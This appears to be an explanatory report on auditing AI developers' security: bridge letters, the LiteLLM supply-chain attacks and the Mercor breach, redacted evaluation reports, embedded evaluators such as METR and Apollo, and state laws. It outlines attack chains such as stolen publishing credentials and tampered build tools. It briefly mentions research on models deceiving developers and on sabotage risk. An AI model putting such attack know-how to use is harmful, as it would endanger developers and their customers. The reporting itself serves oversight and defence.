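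Grant Thornton's *How bridge letters help mind the gap between audit periods* explains that only management can issue a bridge letter and that auditors are not responsible for its content. It warns that a letter covering more than three months becomes less reliable. Salesforce offers its *SOC 1 Bridge (Gap) Letter* (2026) every quarter for one of its products, but only for the financial-reporting examination, and won't write one for an individual customer.

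A bridge letter is worth about as much as any other signed statement from the company. It gives managers a reason to check before they sign, and a false one could help a customer in a later dispute. But the letter contains no test results, and a standard one lets management decide which changes are significant, so Larkfield might connect a new training cluster to its weight store without mentioning it. The hospital will learn more by asking about specific events since June, such as a new supplier, a leaked key, a change to who can approve releases or a break-in that is still under investigation.

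AI has made old evidence about software flaws less useful. According to EY, current models can combine several minor weaknesses into a complete attack within minutes or hours, and annual penetration tests suited a time when few people could do this and the work was slow. EY sells these examinations and would benefit if customers wanted more testing, but METR's experience supports the point. In May 2026, attackers made heavy use of AI agents to look for flaws in METR's public systems, testing stolen passwords and scanning new services as METR launched them.

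Suppose Larkfield's rule is to repair critical flaws within 30 days, and its auditor confirms that it always did. If attackers need one day to turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack, each flaw can leave Larkfield exposed for up to 29 days. That adds up to as many as 58 days a year with two such flaws, and 348 with one a month, which is almost the whole year, even though the control never failed. METR's rule of three days for critical flaws would cut the 348 days to 24.

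Other parts of the report stay accurate for longer. Larkfield's policy on background checks for new employees, for example, probably won't change much in six months. For software, the hospital should ask for recent information, such as how long each critical repair took in the past 90 days and when someone last tested the system by attacking it with AI tools. EY expects customers to ask more questions of this kind and wants future SOC reports to describe continuous testing.

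### The malicious LiteLLM releases

In March 2026, attackers reached suppliers of several leading AI developers through LiteLLM, software that few of those developers' customers had heard of. LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that lets an application use models from many developers through one interface. It often runs where the access keys for all those models are stored, which makes it a valuable target for thieves. TechInformed reports that it is downloaded nearly 95 million times a month.

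The attack began on March 19, when intruders published a malicious version of Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes its code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, identifies three weaknesses: LiteLLM had not locked Trivy to a specific version, all the steps in the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing releases. The malicious scanner could take those passwords when it ran.

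On March 24, the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry where programmers get Python software. The code searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent them out. The later version's code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM. Customers who ran the official Docker image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components.

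Dholakia and Jaff say the packages were live for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's (2026) alert to British health organizations gives times almost three hours apart. At the usual rate, people and automated systems would download LiteLLM about 88,000 times in 40 minutes and 390,000 times in three hours, though many of those downloads would have been of older, safe versions. The damage was wide under either estimate. In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in the attack to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung and Cisco, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

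At the time, LiteLLM's website advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification and offered the reports to business customers. TechInformed cites a TechCrunch report that Delve, a startup accused of helping to produce fraudulent audits, had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Delve denies the accusations and offered its customers free new audits. On March 30, LiteLLM announced it would seek both certifications again. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia named Vanta, another compliance software company, as LiteLLM's partner and promised independent auditors.

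### Mercor and the Anthropic model

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed a breach around the start of April and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack.

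The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have Mercor's data. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, reports a claim of hundreds of gigabytes, while Nolan reports as much as four terabytes, including source code. The group published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor would not say whether its incident was connected to these claims, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that Lapsus$'s samples came from the LiteLLM attack.

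The AI developers mainly worried that the data could reveal how they train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had leaked, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, which cites WIRED. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) lists allegations that the breach exposed contractors' interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims. Even so, by July the company was in talks to double its valuation, according to Dina's *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (2026).

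In late April, news outlets also reported that outsiders were using Mythos Preview, Anthropic's unreleased model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they found the model by combining details from the Mercor breach with the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) describes those details as leaked knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which helped the group guess the model's location. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier's environment. The Next Web reports that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

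These outlets all rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm the link to Mercor. In its later risk report, Anthropic blamed contractors who exploited a flaw to get an access key. In both accounts, the group got in through a contractor. If the Mercor data played a part, the group used it to work out where to look and would still have needed the contractor's access to get in.

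### What a false report would explain

LiteLLM's earlier reports have not been proven false. If they were false, its business customers had been trusting controls that nobody had checked. An honest auditor whose scope included the build pipeline might well have objected to passwords that every step could read, since SOC 2's criteria cover access and software changes. LiteLLM could then have fixed the weakness before March.

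But an honest auditor could also have missed it. LiteLLM could have limited its report to the service it hosts for paying customers and left out the free package. Even with the package in scope, SOC 2 has no fixed rule requiring companies to pin the versions of their tools. And no report finished before March 19 could have warned that someone would tamper with Trivy that day. A false report explains even less of what happened to companies that used the free version, because programmers rarely ask for an audit report before installing a free library.

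LiteLLM's next report provides a partial test. *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*, which LiteLLM published on September 8, announced the result of the work with Vanta and credits an independent auditor without naming the firm. By then LiteLLM had also made its release process more secure. IT-Administrator's German news report *LiteLLM* lists signed images and a rule that only an account tied to one office laptop could publish. On October 21, six weeks after the announcement, attackers published another malicious version.

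*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the release to a mistake in May, when someone put a master key for an experimental agent system in a public code repository. LiteLLM noticed quickly, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10, an intruder used the key to get into the system and found a token belonging to an owner of the company's GitHub account. The token gave the intruder control of all the company's code, and the intruder then obtained tokens from two more engineers.

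Early in the week of the October 21 attack, LiteLLM had temporarily relaxed its approval rule to get bug fixes out faster, letting any two engineers publish a release. The intruder started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the intruder remove the rule anyway. If a customer had asked for a bridge letter on October 15, LiteLLM's managers could honestly have written that they knew of no intrusion, even though the intruder had been inside for five days.

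| What went wrong | Could a false report explain why customers didn't know? | Could an honest report have missed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing passwords open to every build step, March | Yes, if nobody had examined the pipeline | Yes, if the pipeline was out of scope |
| Tampering with Trivy, March 19 | No | Yes, because it came after any existing report |
| Leaked key never cancelled, May to October | No public allegation concerns the September report | Yes, unless the auditor followed that incident to its end |
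| Approval rule relaxed, October | No | Yes, because it came after the report |

The uncancelled key is the one item from October that an auditor might have caught. If the examination covered the summer and included the experimental system, the auditor could have picked the May incident from LiteLLM's list and asked for proof that the key no longer worked. A buyer can ask for the same proof for any leaked key.

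The October attack may also weaken the next report. According to Help Net Security, the attacker deleted the records of the release process, the kind of evidence an auditor would use to test approvals. The accounting firm CohnReznick advises companies to check after an incident whether they still have evidence for the whole audit period. LiteLLM's customers should look for a qualified opinion or an explanation of how the auditor tested controls for October.

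### Whether audited companies suffer fewer breaches

Nobody appears to have published a study comparing breach rates at companies with and without a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, either for AI developers or for companies in general. Research on related questions shows why such a comparison is difficult.

Some studies have measured how investors react to certification. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examines 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certificates and finds that share prices rose more than expected. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) examines 76 ISO 27001 certifications from 2001 to 2018 and finds a significant fall in share prices, but a rise after companies earned Cyber Essentials, a simpler British certificate. Share prices reflect what investors think about costs and sales as well as security, so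 neither study can show whether certified companies suffer fewer break-ins.

Mirtsch et al. (2021) surveyed a sample of 125 to study why companies adopt ISO 27001 and what effects they notice, and note that little company-level research exists. People who have spent a year getting a certificate are not neutral judges of its benefits, and they may not know about undetected break-ins.

Schoenfeld's study of large American companies is more useful for understanding selection. About 29% of S&P 500 companies get SOC audits, and those that handle data for corporate customers are more likely to get them. Such companies are also more attractive to thieves. Suppose companies that hold little data have a 5% chance of a breach each year, and companies that hold a lot have a 10% chance, which an audit cuts by 30%, to 7%. If only the second group gets audits, a simple comparison will show that audited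 companies have a breach rate 40% higher than unaudited ones, even though the audits reduced their risk.

The bias can also make audits look more effective than they are. Companies that already take security seriously find audits easier to pass, so they may get more of them and suffer fewer breaches for reasons unrelated to the audit.

Breaches are also hard to count because many go unreported. *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (2018) tested whether companies' statements about their financial controls predict breaches, using data on 213 breaches at 184 listed companies. It cites industry estimates that the true number of breaches is 3 to 30 times the number reported. If an audited group and an unaudited group each suffer 300 breaches, but the audited group reports one in three and the other reports one in 30, the public record will show 100 breaches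 for the audited group and 10 for the other.

Audits also vary too much to count as a single treatment. Schoenfeld finds that SOC audits are associated with about $900,000 a year in extra audit-related fees, or roughly 3,000 hours of work at an assumed $300 an hour. A startup's $6,000 package can't involve nearly that much work, but a study that recorded only whether each company "has SOC 2" would treat the two audits as equivalent.

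There is better evidence that security measures themselves work. Research on Israeli companies found that adopting more controls made a breach less likely. The research was designed to account for firms often investing in security after a breach. An audit could therefore help if it leads a company to add controls, but it might not if it only documents existing ones.

A stronger study could look at a case where a large customer suddenly requires SOC 2 reports from all its suppliers. It could compare those suppliers with similar companies whose customers made no such demand, and follow both groups for several years. Frontier AI developers would be much harder to study this way because there are only a handful of them, most already say they have SOC 2 reports, and they may keep the most serious thefts secret.

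## Sharing results without exposing sensitive details

Larkfield AI, the invented developer, now has the results of its break-in test. A government that may use its models wants to know which routes to the weights the testers tried, how far they got and what stopped them, so that its own experts can judge whether the conclusion is sound. A thief would want to know the same things, and also which routes nobody tried. If Larkfield publishes only the conclusion, the thief learns little, but readers have to trust the auditor.

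Some details help customers but are of almost no use to thieves. Security engineers have long held that a good defense should work even against someone who knows its design. If Larkfield announced its limit on outgoing data, a thief would learn only that copying the weights takes more than 11 days. But naming a server that is awaiting repair would mainly help the thief. Secrecy can also hide poor work, so a company should be able to explain what harm disclosing each withheld detail would do.

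### Who needs which details

| Detail | What an attacker gains from it | Who should normally get it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of a certificate or report | Almost nothing | The public |
| Scope and period | A hint about which systems nobody examined | The public, in general terms |
| The auditor's opinion | Little, unless it is qualified | The public or customers |
| List of controls | Which defenses to expect | Customers and insurers, under a confidentiality agreement |
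| Exceptions | Where controls tend to fail | Customers, insurers, regulators and the board |
| Architecture | A map of routes to the weights | The auditor, and a regulator's experts on site |
| Unfixed weaknesses | A way in | The staff making repairs, the board, and a regulator that has to act on them |

Insurers need to know more about failures than most customers do, because they are pricing the chance of a loss. The board should hear about every serious unfixed weakness, what a thief could take by using it, and when the repair is due, but directors don't need the commands that exploit it. A regulator may have the power to demand everything, but it should consider carefully whether to take a network diagram off site, since attackers can break into the regulator's systems too.

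Many details become safer to share once the problem they describe is fixed. While Larkfield's contractors keep their access after leaving, publishing that fact would help thieves. Once the accounts expire automatically, disclosing the earlier problem gives readers useful evidence of how Larkfield handles mistakes. Larkfield can therefore withhold a finding until it has fixed the problem, but it should set a disclosure date at the outset so that a weakness it never fixes doesn't stay secret forever.

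### Certificates and SOC 3 reports

An ISO certificate costs nothing to share and is safe to publish, because it leaves out the tests and any nonconformities.

A SOC 3 report, the general-use version of a SOC 2 report, contains more. The accountant applies the same Trust Services Criteria and gives an opinion on whether controls worked over a period. The public can read that opinion, management's assertion and a short description of the system and the company's main commitments. The report leaves out the detailed tests and their results. If Larkfield has paid for a Type 2 examination, a SOC 3 report should cost little more, because the accountant has already done most of the work.

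Larkfield's three late account removals would not appear in its SOC 3 report, so the report could look almost the same as one from a competitor that removed every account on time. A SOC 3 report is still much better than a badge, because it gives the dates, the system's boundaries and the name of the firm that signed it.

### Non-disclosure agreements and trust centers

A SOC 2 report is restricted-use, meant for readers who know enough about the system to understand it. Companies usually add a non-disclosure agreement, which sets out who may read the report, for what purpose and for how long. The reader then sees the controls, tests and exceptions. Both sides may pay for lawyers, which is a bigger burden for a small clinic than for a hospital chain.

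Confidentiality agreements also keep customers from comparing reports. Only a leak revealed the identical wording in the Delve reports, because a customer would normally see just one of them. Larkfield's agreement should therefore let a customer show the report to its own auditor and insurer, and report suspected misconduct to a state board of accountancy.

A trust center automates these requests. Anthropic's public help page, for example, lists the certificates and SOC 2 reports for its commercial products and directs readers to the company's Trust Portal to request copies. The page doesn't name the SOC 2 auditor, the period the report covers or the Trust Services categories, which a hospital would need to know before deciding whether the report is worth a lawyer's time. OpenAI's portal at least shows the periods its SOC 2 reports cover.

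Anthropic's list also includes a "HIPAA-ready configuration". HIPAA is the US health privacy law, and the government issues no certificate for it. Anthropic is offering a contract and a way of setting up the product. A hospital may well need both, but they are a different kind of evidence from an auditor's conclusion, and a reader skimming a page about certifications could easily miss the difference.

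Trust-center software can log each reader, stamp the reader's name on every page and block downloads. The log helps a company trace a leak or tell readers about a correction. View-only access is less convenient for buyers, who may be unable to search the report, compare it with last year's or keep a copy for a later dispute, and a determined leaker can still photograph the screen. For most SOC 2 reports, a stamped, downloadable copy seems the better compromise.

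### Summary letters and redacted reports

After a penetration test, the testers can write a short letter for customers. A poor letter says only "we found no critical vulnerabilities", which would be true even if the testers had spent just three days on a login page. A useful letter from Larkfield's testers might report that they worked for 40 days, started with a contractor's password and tried to copy a decoy file from the weight store. It might add that they found two critical and five serious weaknesses, and that a later retest confirmed Larkfield had fixed six of the seven. Readers learn how hard the testers tried and that one weakness remains, but not where it is. The letter costs little to produce. The main risk is that Larkfield, which pays for it, may press for more favorable wording.

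Customers who need more detail can get a redacted report, while the board or a regulator receives the full version. An independent reviewer can then check that the developer made the redactions honestly. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it gave the evaluator METR redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked.

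A reviewer may also see material left out of a public report without approving its removal. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a February 2026 report, METR read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It did not review whether leaving out the nonpublic evidence was appropriate. Readers should look for an explicit statement of whether the reviewer assessed the omissions.

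Vague redactions can make readers doubt parts of a report that weren't redacted. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report doesn't identify which six of its ten security controls have hidden caveats, so a careful reader has to assume a 60% chance that any given control has one and discount all ten.

### Reading on site and clean teams

Some evidence is too sensitive to send to anyone. A government expert can instead read it at Larkfield's office, on Larkfield's computer, and leave without copies. The expert may see all of the evidence without any of it becoming public, but has to travel there, work quickly and rely on memory. If Larkfield inspects the expert's notes on the way out, it also learns which points worried the government.

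A clean team is a small group that may see secrets but may not share them with the rest of its own organization. Companies planning a merger use clean teams to study each other's prices. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic on similar terms. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This restriction makes a leak less likely, but fewer colleagues can catch the team's mistakes.

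Developers have considered stricter measures, including having company employees watch assessors at work and barring assessors from working at two labs at once, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, which carries Reuters' reporting. An engineer is unlikely to speak frankly about their boss with a company observer in the room. The ban on working at two labs would harm the evidence less, but it would leave fewer experts available when they are already scarce.

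RUSI, the British defense and security institute, has tried to replace such case-by-case bargaining with a common framework. It held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts in all, including staff of AI developers. The resulting taxonomy has seven risks of giving outsiders access:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
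- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after the work is over

The last three are the most relevant to a security audit, because the auditors rarely need to handle the model itself. An auditor might email a diagram to the wrong person, lose a password, or still have a working account a year after the audit.

RUSI's matrix rates the severity of each risk for six kinds of access, from querying a model to accessing its internals, its training data and the computers that run it. RUSI then classifies protections as technical, procedural or contractual, and assigns each to the developer, the evaluator or both. For the government expert's visit, Larkfield could disable the computer's data ports, the government could send someone with security clearance, and both could sign an agreement on what the expert may repeat.

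The framework gives only indicative severity ratings, and it covers private evaluators of closed models, not government regulators. Google, one of the companies that would grant the access, helped fund the work. RUSI wants incident reporting and periodic review, which would let experts replace some of their guesses with experience. Security auditors would need to extend the matrix to buildings, access logs and conversations with staff.

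### Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer chip that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program inside. Larkfield could load its transfer log and approval records into an enclave, where a program written by the auditor would count the transfers that lacked two approvals. Both sides would inspect the program first, and the auditor would receive only the count.

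The known trials with AI have been small, and they tested models rather than security controls. The nonprofit OpenMined ran one with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. They used GPT-2, a public model from 2019, in place of a secret model, and the test questions were also public. In 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that ran standard tests on Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. These trials showed that the method can work, but they involved no real secrets, so nobody had much reason to attack it.

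An enclave on the developer's own premises is vulnerable to tampering because the developer has both a motive to cheat and physical access to the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers described a device, built for less than $1,000, that could let someone who can open the computer extract secret keys from current server chips. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks like this. An auditor could seal the machine or place it in a neutral data center, but both add cost, and using a data center moves Larkfield's records off its premises.

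With a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware, Larkfield can prove the result of a calculation on secret data without revealing the data. In 2024, researchers at the University of Waterloo produced such proofs for a language model with 13 billion parameters, taking up to 15 minutes for each run of the model. At that speed, proofs for a 1,000-question test would take more than ten days on one machine. If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a model 100 times larger would need 25 hours for each question.

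Hashing is a much cheaper cryptographic tool that is already in wide use. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file. Every night, Larkfield could hash its transfer log and send the hash to its auditor. At the end of the year, the auditor would recalculate the hashes, and any mismatch would show that someone had rewritten the log. Larkfield could also publish the hash of its full audit report, so a regulator who receives the report later can confirm that it is the version the auditor signed.

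None of these methods covers events that Larkfield didn't record. If an engineer copies the weights by a route that the log doesn't cover, the hash will match, the enclave will report no missing approvals, and a proof would be correct, but none of them would reveal the theft.

### Publication terms for assessors inside the company

Assessors who work inside a developer see far more than they can publish, so what everyone else learns depends largely on their contract. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive said such assessors should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Yet according to The Indian Express, as of October 5 both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. The newspaper also describes an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's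 consent. Anthropic objected that this account didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on October 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier, so Anthropic's "no veto" promise does not apply to every outside evaluator.

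OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Depending on the task, they may see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the detailed terms for one of them, Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

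| Term | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company computers and office space | Six people for four months |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods; mainly staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redactions | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
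| Assessor's right to respond | METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
| What staff tell the assessors | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Fixing the redaction categories in advance is an advantage because neither side knows yet which findings will be embarrassing. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic's promise that METR can describe redactions as long as it doesn't reveal their contents. But the public list of categories gives little detail, and one broad category could undo the benefit. Anthropic withholds model architecture partly because METR's staff may later work with other developers, although it says it will try to share architectural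 details when they matter enough.

OpenAI's rule about staff conversations protects it from gossip and misunderstandings. But suppose a Larkfield engineer tells an assessor that managers switched off the alarms on the weight store for a weekend, and no log survives. Under the same rule, the assessor would ask Larkfield to confirm the story. If Larkfield refused, the report could say that the company had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited the conclusions, but readers would not learn about the alarms.

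Under the terms it announced, OpenAI can also request delays in publication. A short delay to repair a flaw is reasonable. But if OpenAI plans to replace the assessed model within months, even a moderate delay could make the findings useless to anyone deciding whether to rely on that model. The published report should therefore disclose any delay OpenAI requested and its length.

The other three agreements differ. Transluce is examining OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks and can't tell the public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and will publish some of what it learns. METR's first task at OpenAI covers a single large training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

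In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, also complains that the assessors have no access to Slack, where employees talk to one another, and that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavorable, though it may withhold them to protect security or intellectual property. An outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had withheld data for one of those permitted reasons or because they were unfavorable.

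On paper, METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of these. Anthropic compares them to placing examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The law requires banks to accept their examiners, whereas METR is there only because Anthropic allows it.

### A report with most of its evidence removed

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is a good test of what readers can still learn from a heavily redacted report. It concerns how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but redaction could remove evidence from a security audit in the same way. METR staff studied internal data and held about 15 interviews from August 12 to October 29. According to the newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative.

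The embedded team's terms did not apply to this assessment, which had begun earlier. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted information, which they did.

The public version still describes the kinds of data METR received, from test scores for unreleased models to staff surveys. It also discloses that Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive and that the interviews excluded certain topics. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, METR explains that a table lists which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

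The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also gives the main measurement, METR's estimate that benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, a year of recent progress would have taken between 18 and 34 months. Readers can't rerun the tests on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Those models affect the conclusion, because someone looking only at public ones could argue that scores jumped once but the underlying pace hardly changed.

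The causes of the acceleration are harder to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the obstacles changed several times during the work, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view. On both points, readers have very little to go on besides METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on it more than is ideal.

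How much to trust that judgment depends partly on METR's interests. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's interests are less clear, because the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress could please investors but alarm regulators. Readers therefore can't easily guess which conclusion the missing evidence would support.

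Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Both reasons are plausible, but preventing a race benefits the public, while protecting a commercial secret mainly benefits Anthropic. A reader would therefore want to know which reason accounts for each redaction.

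The report is good evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up substantially, perhaps to about twice the old rate, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The report is much weaker evidence about what will happen next, and a legislator who has to act on that question should ask to read the full version.

Earlier METR reports show that redactions can be harmless. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, its employee Lucas Sato wrote that the missing material did not affect the conclusions. He listed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a one-sentence statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart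 from exceptions noted in the text. Readers can use such a statement to judge how far to rely on the public version.

### The minimum for a redacted summary

A summary that leaves out most of an audit can still be useful if it states the scope, the period, the auditor, the criteria and the conclusion, along with the kind of each redaction and the reason for it. Larkfield's might look like this:

| Item | Larkfield's summary |
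|---|---|
| Scope | The weight store, its backups, the research cluster and the API servers. The data center operator's own controls are excluded |
| Period | January to June 2027. The break-in tests took place in May and June |
| Auditor | The firm's legal name, the person who signed, and who paid |
| Criteria | RAND's SL3 measures, tested against ten specialists with six months and no inside help |
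| Conclusion | The testers did not obtain a complete copy of the decoy file. One serious weakness remains, with repair due by September 1 |
| First redaction | Four pages of network diagrams, withheld because they would help an attacker. The conclusion does not depend on them |
| Second redaction | Two paragraphs on the remaining weakness, withheld until the repair. The conclusion depends on them |
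| Third redaction | One table of hardware prices, withheld for commercial reasons. The conclusion does not depend on it |

Larkfield's summary also indicates whether the conclusion depends on each missing part, which most readers will want to know first. The auditor should write these entries, because Larkfield has an interest in making every omission seem minor. California already requires large developers to describe and justify redactions in some published safety documents.

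Sometimes even a description of the withheld text would reveal the secret, a problem METR faced in November. Larkfield would reveal the sensitive detail if it wrote that it had withheld "a paragraph about the badge readers on the north entrance". It can use a broader label instead, such as "physical security". It should also let someone outside the company, such as a regulator's expert, read the full text and publicly confirm that the label and the reason for withholding it are accurate.

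## Requiring audits by law, contract or industry agreement

Larkfield has commissioned its audits because customers asked for them or its own managers wanted to know the results. It could have narrowed their scope, or stopped them after a bad year. A legislature, a large buyer or an insurer can limit that freedom. In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. Most other rules give developers more discretion.

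### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online copy of the law, lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" against unauthorized changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders, and how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them.

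The law requires developers to describe these things, but it doesn't require an audit or set a minimum level of protection. If Larkfield grew large enough to be covered, it could probably comply by writing that it hires outside assessors when its managers see a need. But if it wrote that outsiders try to steal a decoy file every year, and then skipped a year, it would break the law. SB 53 therefore makes voluntary promises enforceable, which gives developers a reason to keep them vague.

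There is no audit requirement that a SOC 2 report or an ISO certificate could satisfy. However, a developer must explain how it incorporates national and international standards, and it could cite ISO 27001 there. If its framework promised to maintain that certification, losing it could put the developer in breach of the framework.

The law also does not define "unreleased". The word could cover all weights that a company keeps to itself, including those behind a public API, or only the weights of models that nobody outside the company can use yet. The first reading fits the law's purpose better, since thieves want the weights of popular models too.

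The duty to report incidents has a larger gap, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied Larkfield's best model and quietly used it at home, Larkfield would probably not have to report the theft under this rule.

The public can read the framework, minus redactions. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* permits redactions to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years. The section does not expressly give any official the right to read that text. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue.

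New York's RAISE Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an agreed amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act close to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

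New York's amended act doesn't require an audit either. *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists the same ten subjects but is slightly more demanding, because developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each one. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but the definition of such an incident again leaves out thefts that injure nobody.

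The more promising difference is that New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets a new office in the state's financial regulator make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. The office might use that power to make developers disclose who tested their security and when. Ordering an audit would be a bigger step, and a developer could argue in court that the legislature never authorized it.

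### The Illinois audit

California came close to requiring audits in 2024 with an earlier bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments that would have made them compulsory from 2028, but the governor vetoed the bill. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) lists it as defunct.

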